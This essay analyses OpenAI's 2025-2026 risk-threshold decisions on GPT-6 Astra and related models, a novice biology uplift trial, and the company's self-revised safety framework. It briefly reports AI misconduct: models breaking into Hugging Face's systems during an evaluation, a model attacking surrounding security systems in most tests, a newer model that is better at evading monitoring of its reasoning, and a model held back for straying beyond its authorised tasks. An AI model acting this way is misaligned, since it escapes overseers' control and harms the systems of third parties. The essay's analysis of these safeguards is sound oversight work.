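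### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI has several times applied safeguards before it knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. In June 2025, it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and as a precaution treated it as High in biology. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, Axios reported. In February 2026, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in that area.

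The reasoning resembles the choice of threshold for a hospital alarm. Let *C* be the cost of unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model and *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous one without them. The safeguards are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous is above

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If failing to take precautions with a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as taking them needlessly with a safe one, precautions are justified when the probability of danger is above 1%. Nobody knows how large these harms really are, but if the first is much larger than the second, even a small probability of danger justifies precautions.

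OpenAI did this again with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A July incident had added to the pressure, when a different set of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation.

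OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for the company's latest models intended for release. It also describes a new monitoring system for training and evaluation. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

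OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a test of attacks using known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. The company therefore also tested it on 20 flaws made public more recently and on well-defended software, where it found previously unknown flaws. The confirmation came 25 days after the precaution of 7 August and showed that the precaution was justified.

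OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards, including classifiers that detect misuse and limits on who gets the most advanced abilities. But refusals alone would fail far more often than other industries allow.

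The company also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, although by the rule of three Astra's true rate could still be above zero.

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and classified both as Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on a test using recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical,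 so this increase could not change the classification, but the company did tighten its restrictions.

The same precaution is harder to apply in biology, where OpenAI classified both models as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts they are Critical in biology but isn't confident. That uncertainty matters if the test is "cannot rule out". He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning, one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on.

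### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

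Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

The trial cannot rule out that the models helped. On the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

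Other results suggest a modest benefit. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models that beat experts on written biology tests may therefore help beginners in the laboratory much less than their scores suggest.

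These results make OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 look cautious, but they don't show that it was wrong. A much larger trial couldn't settle that either, because OpenAI never said whether an increase of 1.4 times would count as "meaningful" help. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. Before the next trial, a developer could state what size of effect would move a model up or down a level.

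The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, and people may become better at using them. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

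The trial was also slow. Almost eight months passed between its start and the publication of its results in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after confirming that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. At that pace, a laboratory trial will usually cover models that the company has already replaced, so developers will have to classify new models with faster and less realistic tests.

### Companies that revise their own limits

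A drug manufacturer can ask for a higher impurity limit, but a regulator decides whether to grant it. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also change the rules when they become inconvenient.

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Sixteen months later, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks after that, the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the safeguards were sufficient for release.

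A critic could fairly say that OpenAI decided what controls a Critical model needs when it already had one it wanted to sell. This carries the same danger as a safety case that starts from its conclusion. OpenAI can answer that it specified stricter controls on 7 August and paused the work that did not meet them, which is arguably what its halt rule required. It also did not change the threshold. Its September 2026 definition of Critical is almost word for word the one from April 2025, and it applied that definition to its own most valuable product.

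OpenAI justifies the rewrite by saying that recent progress calls for a broader framework that covers both training and release. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it happened before the models involved had been released to anyone. But OpenAI could have published a standard for Critical models at any time in those 16 months. The FDA's change plans for medical devices, by contrast, set the acceptance criteria before the results arrive.

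The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change to its own safeguards, and judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent a sudden collapse in safeguards, but OpenAI's limit, unlike one fixed by an outsider, still depends on the behaviour of the least careful company. If that company keeps lowering its standards, OpenAI may keep lowering its own, as long as they remain stricter.

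By November 2026, OpenAI had begun to require safety cases like those for driverless cars, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and had cut frontier training off from the live internet. Both measures are stricter than before, but OpenAI still judges the result itself.

### Costs to users

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at first than it ultimately wanted. The safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but when software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

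Most people such a monitor stops are probably innocent, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. Suppose one task in 10,000 is attempted misuse, and the monitor catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging one legitimate task in 1,000. Then about ten of every 11 tasks it flags will be legitimate.

The restrictions also reduce safety in one respect, because they hinder security researchers who use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges the default limits in GPT-6.2 block some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. Early tests had also found the new models easier to trick than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what they refuse. The restrictions users face may therefore result from this weakness as well as from the models' greater ability.

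Better training can reduce this drawback. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

At the extreme, a danger threshold could keep a model from ever being released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Axios that some of their unreleased systems might never reach the public. Neither company has announced such a policy. Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, and that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.
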